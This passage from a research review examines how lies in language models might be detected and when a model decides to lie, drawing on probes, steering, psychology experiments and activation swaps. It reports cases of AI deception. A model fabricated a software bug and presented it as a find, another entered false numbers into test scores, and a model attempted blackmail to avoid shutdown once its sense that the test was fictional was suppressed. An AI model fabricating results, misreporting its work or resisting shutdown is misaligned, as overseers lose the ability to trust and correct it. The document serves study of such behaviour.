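Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried a different kind of detector. They gathered about 200,000 examples in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model without this training. The detectors worked on new kinds of lie when these were superficially similar to the ones used in training. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in one task also caught models that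 pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help detect lies in role-play.

Mixing more kinds of lie into the training data didn't improve transfer either, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues found their probes kept improving up to the full 153,000 training examples. The two results may be compatible, because the probes read activations, while the other method trains the model to report on itself. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, the model picked a wrong option because it was marked with a star, then gave a different reason. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star, no amount of training on its reports will reveal the lie, if it is one. Their test used finished transcripts, so it doesn't show when or how the model decided.

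### Reading a lie and causing one

Unlike these detectors, steering can test whether a direction found in one kind of lie can change another. Luikham tried both detection and steering in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with instructed and spontaneous lies. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed ones, compared with 89.3% for probes trained on instructed lies and tested on spontaneous ones.

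Deception in general carried over from instructed to spontaneous replies much better than the type of deception did. The directions for the two settings, taken from the reply tokens, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for unrelated directions, which suggests a shared component. But a probe trained on instructed replies to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers identified only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions.

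For fabrication, the directions from instructed lies controlled spontaneous lies better than the directions from spontaneous lies did. Steering against the instructed direction turned 96.6% of spontaneous fabrications into answers that the judging model rated as honest, compared with 86.2% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions. The number of fabrications was small, so the gap between 96.6% and 86.2% may be due to chance.

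At the last token of the prompt, which gave the best steering directions, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost unrelated, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. However, Luikham measured those cosines at layer 35 but steered layers 19 to 32. If the directions are just as unrelated in the steered layers, there may be two separate ways to make this model fabricate, and successful steering across settings wouldn't show that instructed and spontaneous lies normally use the same mechanism.

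Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what affects its output. Steering along directions specific to one kind of claim made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may contain a general truth signal that has little effect on its answers.

### Examples that nobody can label with confidence

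To test whether a detector works on strategic deception, researchers need examples that are definitely strategic. Smith and Chughtai describe three reasons why these are hard to find.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make her believe anything. Telling a reflex from a strategy requires experiments, such as checking whether the behaviour changes when the listener becomes suspicious.

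In other cases the model may be writing fiction. One widely used test casts it as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression, as a novelist might. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.

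A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and Chughtai told Gemini that it was Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They think Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case the claim was false but honest.

They examine several ways around these problems. One is to look for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did. This makes examples much easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another is to use the model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intention to deceive. But this labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, so a detector could score well on these labels by catching only the deception that the model states.

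Training a model organism doesn't settle the matter either, because training changes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes. Cooney and colleagues found that an older organism, which supposedly believed the user was a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. They also point out that an organism's makers can prove it is lying only after detecting its hidden belief in at least one setting, so their tests include only lies that somebody already knows how to detect.

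Deception that turns up in ordinary use is less artificial, but it has even more possible explanations. The remaining option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope they work on strategic ones. Smith and Chughtai object that nobody can currently test whether this works, though they don't claim it will fail. They argue that developers would need such a test before a detector's result could justify a costly step, such as pausing a model's deployment.

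Labelling is a problem even for simpler lies. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' original labels when it reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the labels in one setting of *Liars' Bench*, and it disagreed with 34% of those marking Llama's answers as lies and 13% of those marking them as honest. If all these disagreements were labelling errors, a perfect detector would agree with 66% of the lie labels and 87% of the honest labels, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. Some of the poor scores in this field may therefore be due to labelling errors in the tests.

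### A detector that transfers and a mechanism that is shared

Even if these problems were solved and a detector caught every lie, simple or complex, it might not show whether the decision to lie comes first. One model could decide to lie and then invent a story, while another could have several stories ready and pick a false one at the last moment. Both may represent the lie as false once they have written it, so a probe that reads the finished reply would catch both, and its success would not be evidence for either order.

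Smith and Chughtai mention a feature of this kind, which responds to any false statement whether or not the model produced it. It would be useful for detecting lies even though it plays no part in producing them. Most of the successful detectors above read the reply or an answer to a later question, after the model has both decided to lie and worked out the lie. Interventions are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Removing the same few attention heads can make a model tell the truth in a biography as well as in a one-word answer, and the heads that Merrill and Srivastava found in a card game also mattered in their other four settings.

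A detector can also fail when the mechanism is the same throughout. Let y be 1 if the model is lying and −1 if it is honest. Let z be 1 if the prompt asks for deception and −1 if it asks for honesty. Suppose a probe picks up both and computes

score = y + 2z

and calls every positive score a lie. If the model always obeys in training, y equals z, so lies score 3 and honest replies −3, and the probe looks perfect.

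Suppose every prompt instructs the model to be honest, but it sometimes lies anyway. Lies score −1 and honest replies −3. The AUROC is still 1 because every lie ranks above every honest reply, but the balanced accuracy is 0.5 because the probe classifies every reply as honest. The first detector in the table of trained organisms shows a milder version, with an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.52. If the model disobeys both kinds of prompt, lies score −1 and honest replies 1, which reverses the ranking, as in the Gemma result of 0.147. Other explanations would also fit these results. In all three cases of the example, the signal y is equally strong, and a probe trained on more varied data could have detected it.

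There may also be no such signal to find. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, and an opponent can learn to expect this. Yet the program needn't contain a representation of that kind of attack, since the search can find each one separately. Smith and Chughtai think language models are unlikely to work in exactly this way, but they expect the simpler kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. If they are right, a detector may miss a new kind of lie without being faulty, and even a complete account of how a model turns "True" into "False" might not apply to the car seller's lie.

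## Experiments that could separate the two steps

Psychologists have tried to separate how people decide to lie from how they make up the lie. They vary whether a person is free to choose between lying and telling the truth, and how many lies are available, while keeping the rest of the task the same. An experiment on a language model could vary the same two things, but it would need a measure other than response time.

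### Lying about a coloured square

Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, showed students a coloured square and timed how quickly they named its colour, truthfully or falsely. On some trials the computer told them whether to lie. On others they chose, and pressed a key for "truth" or "lie" before the square appeared. In another experiment, the students were always told whether to lie, but the square could be one of either two or three possible colours, which left them one or two possible lies.

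| Condition | Truth (ms) | Lie (ms) | Extra time for lying (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, told whether to lie | 669 | 763 | 94 |
| Two colours, free to choose | 708 | 770 | 62 |
| Two colours, told whether to lie (other students) | 813 | 866 | 53 |
| Three colours, told whether to lie (other students) | 808 | 937 | 129 |

Having a second possible lie more than doubled the extra time, so choosing a lie seems to take time. A third possible lie made no significant difference (875 and 888 ms), which suggests that the delay comes from having to choose rather than from checking each option in turn. In a final experiment, the researchers barred students from using one of three colours as a lie. When this left only one possible lie, the students answered about 50 ms faster than when they had two, as if they had never considered the forbidden colour.

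Choosing freely slowed truthful answers by 39 ms but hardly slowed lies, which was less expected. Williams and colleagues suggest that people who choose consider both answers and then have to suppress the one they reject, even if it is the lie. But their students chose before they saw the square, so they couldn't have known which colour would be the lie. Because the design put the decision first, it can't show which step comes first when people are left to themselves.

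### Does a liar start from the truth?

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (2013) describes a model by Walczyk and his co-workers in which a question usually brings the truth to mind automatically. The person then decides whether to lie, and only then constructs a lie that fits the situation. With a rehearsed lie, the person only has to remember to lie and recall the prepared answer.

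In *Lying relies on the truth*, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere (2014) tested whether the truth helps people to lie or only gets in the way. Students answered yes-no questions such as "Are you a student?", and the colour of the key word showed whether they had to lie. They also had to ignore the word "YES" or "NO", which appeared above and below the key word. When lying, they made errors on 11.2% of trials if the distracting word was the true answer, compared with 15.6% if it was the lie they had to give. They were also 22 ms faster when it was the true answer. If the truth were only an obstacle, seeing it should have made lying slower and less accurate, so the result fits a two-step process in which people retrieve the truth and then reverse it.

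The effect was larger when the distracting word was true on 75% of trials than when it was true on 25%, as expected if people use the word to find the truth. Still, the students lied faster when they saw meaningless symbols than when they saw either word. Debey and colleagues doubt that the symbols were a fair baseline, because real words take more effort to ignore. They also cite an earlier study by Walczyk's group in which 76% of participants said that they lied to yes-no questions by saying the opposite of the truth, as a NOT gate would. But these questions had only one possible lie, so, as with models, the answers don't show how people choose a lie when several are possible.

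Instructing participants to lie causes problems in this field too. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* (2016) reports that offenders were slower and made nearly twice as many errors when told to lie, and notes that the instruction had removed the decision to lie from the task.

A later version of Walczyk's theory says how people decide. They act as if they compared the expected value of lying with that of telling the truth,

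M = Σ pᵢvᵢ (lying) − Σ pⱼvⱼ (truth)

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is how good or bad it would be. Suppose an unfaithful husband thinks that confessing has a 90% chance of ending in divorce (−5) and a 10% chance of only damaging the marriage (−1). Confessing is then worth −4.6. If a denial has an 80% chance of working (+3) and a 20% chance of ending in divorce (−5), it is worth 1.4, so M is 6 and he lies.

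Like the car seller, the husband needs some idea of the lie before he can estimate its chance of working, but in the theory, people construct the lie after deciding to tell it. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical test of the decision to lie component*, asked 75 students whether they would lie in ten imagined situations, then had them write down the lie and rate the consequences. Their choices were associated with the consequences they expected from telling the truth, but not with those they expected from lying. This is the pattern we would expect if people decided whether to lie before they had a lie to evaluate. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the students rated the consequences only after choosing.

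Some lies may not go through these stages. *Deception and Cognitive Load* (2016) contrasts Walczyk's theory of serious lies with McCornack's theory of everyday lies, which speakers probably create and edit "on the go". McCornack's theory is close to the view that there is no single moment of decision.

### Why timing a model doesn't help

A person who has to pick between two lies can take 70 milliseconds longer to answer. A transformer can't spend extra layers on a single token, because every token goes through the same number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct runs its 32 layers whether it names Canberra as Australia's capital or chooses among several wrong cities, so the time it takes doesn't measure how much work the lie needed.

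Layer depth can't reliably substitute for response time. A harder answer may become readable in a later layer, but a layer does many computations in parallel, so a model could do the extra work of choosing a lie without using more layers. A model that writes out its reasoning can take longer by writing more, but the amount it writes also depends on its style. Response times therefore don't carry over to language models, but researchers can still vary whether the model is free to choose and which lies it can use, then look for the effects inside the network.

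### A question with several possible lies

The following proposed design doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here. The model plays a quiz, and a member of the rival team asks it for the capital of Australia. Its team gains a point if the rival gets the answer wrong and loses two if the rival catches it lying. The prompt contains no instruction to lie. Researchers would adjust the points until the model lies in about half of its samples, and would use only questions that it answers correctly in a neutral setting.

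Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth are all plausible false answers. In each version of the prompt, the rival mentions that he has already ruled out one of these cities, chosen at random. This idea comes from the forbidden colour in the last experiment by Williams and colleagues. If he has ruled out Sydney, the model will probably lie with another city, so the lie changes while the question and the true answer stay the same.

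The prompt ends with a list that gives each city a random letter, and the model must end its reply with a letter. Because the list comes after the question, the model can't have seen it while processing earlier tokens. If "Melbourne" can be read from the model's processing of those earlier tokens, and nobody has mentioned Melbourne by then, it must have come from the model. A second version would leave out the list and let the model name any city, in case the list suggests the lies.

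Researchers would then record four labels for each run and train a probe for each one at every layer and token position:

- the truth (Canberra)
- the decision (honest or lying)
- the chosen lie (say, Melbourne)
- the output symbol (say, K)

As in the secret-bit game, the random letters make it possible to distinguish the answer from the symbol, and fitting the probes on honest and lying runs together makes it possible to distinguish the truth from the answer.

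An honest run has no chosen lie, but it may have a candidate, which is the false city the model would have named if it had lied. Researchers can estimate the candidate by sampling the same prompt many times and taking the most common false answer. If that answer is Melbourne, the estimate doesn't show whether the model had already worked out Melbourne during the honest run or would have come up with it only after deciding to lie.

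Adding a condition that explicitly instructs the model to lie would also be worthwhile. If the steps came in the same order with and without the instruction, we could learn much more about uninstructed lies from the many existing results on instructed ones.

### Runs that are identical until the texts diverge

Sampling one prompt repeatedly prevents differences in prompt wording between honest and lying runs. But runs with the same text so far also have the same activations, as in Shkolnikov's test with secret choices. If the reply is a single letter, honest and lying runs are identical at every layer of every position before it, so any probe of those activations would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

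If the random draw of the letter settles the outcome, the model has only a leaning before the draw, so a probe's failure to find an earlier decision isn't a weakness of the probe.

To test which step comes first in the text, researchers can let the model write a few sentences before the answer letter and sample many continuations from the end of each sentence. Merrill and Srivastava counted only how many continuations were deceptive. When several lies are possible, researchers can also count how often each one appears.

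Suppose the rival has ruled out Perth. After the model's third sentence, 90 of 100 continuations lie, and 31 of them name Sydney, 30 Melbourne and 29 Brisbane. Given the text so far, the model will very likely lie, but it could name any of the three cities. If instead only 50 of 100 continuations lie and 47 of those name Melbourne, the content of the lie is nearly settled before the decision to tell it.

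The second pattern could mislead researchers if Melbourne is simply the model's default wrong answer. The model would then name it in nearly every lie, even if it constructed no lie until after deciding to lie. Researchers should therefore pick questions where the false answers are about equally likely at the start, and look for the point where one becomes more likely than the others.

To find which step comes first in the layers, researchers have to compare different prompts. One set of stakes may lead to lies in 20% of samples and another in 80%, and the activations before the reply will differ. The probe should predict the rate of lying rather than the outcome of a single run, which is partly chance. It could still learn to recognise the wording of the stakes, so the test prompts should describe the stakes in new words and include cases where the same stakes lead to different rates of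 lying.

### Swapping one state at a time

Probes only find representations that might encode the decision or the lie. To test these candidates, researchers can use interchange interventions, which come from the theory of causal abstraction. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For this quiz, the algorithm has three variables (the truth, the decision and the prepared lie), and it outputs the lie if the decision is to lie and the truth otherwise. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the researcher then takes a representation from the network's run on one input and puts it into the network's run on another. If this changes the network's output in the same way that swapping the matching variable changes the algorithm's output, that is evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

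Activation patching can serve as an interchange intervention. The important addition is that the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. This helps with the problem that a patch may turn a lie into the truth simply by copying in a finished answer. If the copied state comes from a question about another country, the possible explanations lead to different words:

| Copied state | Source run | Run that receives it | Output if the state is what researchers think it is | Output that would reveal a mistake |
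|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Lies about Brazil ("Rio de Janeiro") | Honest about Australia, candidate lie Melbourne | Melbourne | Rio de Janeiro |
| Decision | Honest about Brazil ("Brasília") | Lies about Australia ("Melbourne") | Canberra | Brasília |
| Lie | Lies about Australia ("Sydney") | Lies about Australia ("Melbourne") | Sydney | Canberra |
| Lie | Lies about Australia ("Sydney") | Honest about Australia | Canberra | Sydney |

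The first row is the most useful. If the model answers Melbourne, the copied state has made it lie without supplying the lie. If it answers Rio de Janeiro, the copied state contains the finished lie. If it still answers Canberra, the state may play no part in the decision, or the model may have recovered from the swap. In a true-false experiment, the source run's lie would often be the same word as the receiving run's own lie, so the output would fit both of the first two explanations.

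The third row tests whether the model can exchange one lie for another. The fourth tests whether it ignores a prepared lie when answering honestly. Researchers could then combine the swaps by copying both Sydney, as the prepared lie, and a decision to lie into an honest run. If both labels are right, the model should answer Sydney.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the output is one of five cities, random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.2.

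A decision may not occupy numbers of its own in the residual stream. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore defines distributed interchange interventions, which translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these and translate back. With a rotation R, and P selecting the coordinates to swap, the new activation is

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − P)Rh₁ + PRh₂]

where h₁ comes from the run that receives the state and h₂ from the source run. A training procedure finds the R that makes the swaps produce the predicted outputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues with making this work on large language models. Since the procedure searches for a rotation that works, good accuracy on the training questions is weak evidence, and researchers should test it on countries they haven't used before.

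Repeating the swaps at each layer can help show which step comes first, because a copied decision can only affect later layers. If the model works out the lie before deciding to tell it, copying in the decision late in the network should still produce the lie. If the model works out the lie only after deciding, a late copy arrives after the layers that would have done that work, and the model should stay honest or give an odd answer.

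### Swaps that already work

Researchers at Anthropic have done closely related swaps on current models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduce the Jacobian lens, an improved logit lens. It first estimates how changes at a given layer affect what the model says now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses this average J to read the activation:

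lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where W is the unembedding. The ordinary logit lens assumes that J changes nothing. The new lens finds readable words in earlier layers, though roughly the first third of the network remains mostly uninterpretable.

In one experiment, researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. They told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and to consider whether to repeat or switch. By the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model's answer flipped in both directions.

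This is quite similar to swapping a decision. It also suggests a way around the problem that a lens shows only words, and a decision may not appear as a word. If a decision to lie does appear as a word such as "fake", researchers could use the same lens to time both the decision and the lie. But there is only one way to switch between A and B, so the experiment has the same limitation as true-false lies. The prompt also linked each outcome to a strategy, which left the model little to decide.

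Other swaps in the work changed content. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the unspoken intermediate step "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with such a step, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. Swapping the decision to lie and the false city separately could likewise show where in the network each step of a lie occurs.

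The work also covers dishonest behaviour in safety audits. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a piece of software, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. "Fake" stayed in the readings while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt. In another case, "manipulation" appeared as the model typed false numbers into a file of test scores.

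These cases show that the lens can detect something about a deception while the model is still preparing it. But they are individual transcripts, and the word "fake" doesn't show whether the model had already worked out the details of the invented bug. The word could also describe an option the model was considering rather than a decision, which would explain why it remained while the model wavered.

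### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions for the proposed quiz:

| Test | The choice comes last | The intention comes first | There is no single moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the candidate lie in honest runs | Readable about as well as in lying runs | Absent, apart from familiar wrong answers | More readable the closer the run came to lying |
| Reading lying runs layer by layer | The false city appears before the decision | The decision appears before the false city | Both grow stronger together |
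| Sampling continuations partway through the text | Lies agree on one city while honest endings are still common | Nearly all continuations lie but name different cities | The rate of lying and the agreement on a city both rise in small steps |
| Copying in the decision late in the network | Produces the prepared lie | Produces no well-formed lie | Changes the chance of a lie a little |
| Ruling out the most plausible lies | The model lies less often | The model lies about as often, but less convincingly | The rate of lying shifts at many points in the text |

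The last column describes the gradual form of the view. If only the model as a whole can be said to decide, swapping a small part of its state from one run into another should never transfer the decision cleanly, although swapping nearly all of it might.

Late copying would probably be the most informative test, because it would show whether the model can use a lie when it is too late to build one. The experiment in the last row is the easiest to run because it needs no access to the network, but its results are easier to misread. A rival who has already ruled out three cities knows something about Australia, so the model might lie less because he seems harder to fool, without having compared any lies.

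The results could also be mixed. A model may always have Sydney available because it is a famous city, yet have to search for a lie once the rival has ruled Sydney out. The decision to lie would then appear to come after the lie in some prompts and before it in others, and both descriptions could be correct.

### What could go wrong

A state can be readable without affecting the answer being studied. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. When they asked which language the passage was in, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer. When they asked for a famous author in that language, the swap made the model name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. "Sydney" could likewise be readable in an honest run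 and have nothing to do with lying, so the readings in the first two rows of the predictions need support from swaps.

Conversely, a state may matter even if swapping it has no effect. Another part of the network may carry the same information, or later layers may work it out again from the prompt. Researchers can check for this by holding the copied state in place in every later layer. Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of clamping to trace indirect effects. When they swapped the part of a concept's representation that their lens doesn't cover, 28% of answers changed. Only 6% changed when they also stopped the swap from affecting the part the lens does cover, so most of the effect was indirect.

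Coarse measurements can also make one step seem to come before the other when it doesn't, as the overlapping windows of layers in Huan and colleagues' experiments could have done. Measuring only some of the layers causes a similar problem. The Jacobian lens results cover 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4% of the network's depth apart. A claim that the decision comes first should be based on a difference in depth that is clearly larger than this spacing and appears across many questions.

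The model may also build part of the lie at tokens before the reply begins, as Llama-2 seemed to do. If researchers swapped what they think is the decision only at the start of the reply, they might wrongly conclude that it wasn't a decision. They should first swap it at every position after the question, then leave out positions one by one to see which are necessary.

More than one algorithm might reach high accuracy, as happened in the small XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues trained. Researchers should therefore write down an algorithm for each view and test them all with the same swaps. An accidental match is less likely when the model could tell several different lies, because the algorithm has to predict which city the model names, not just that the answer is false.

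Finally, the model may not treat the quiz as a real situation. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. A model that sees the quiz as a game might likewise name Melbourne as a move in the game, without thinking of a rival it could mislead. Researchers could look for the same words in the quiz runs and check whether removing their directions changes the order of the steps.
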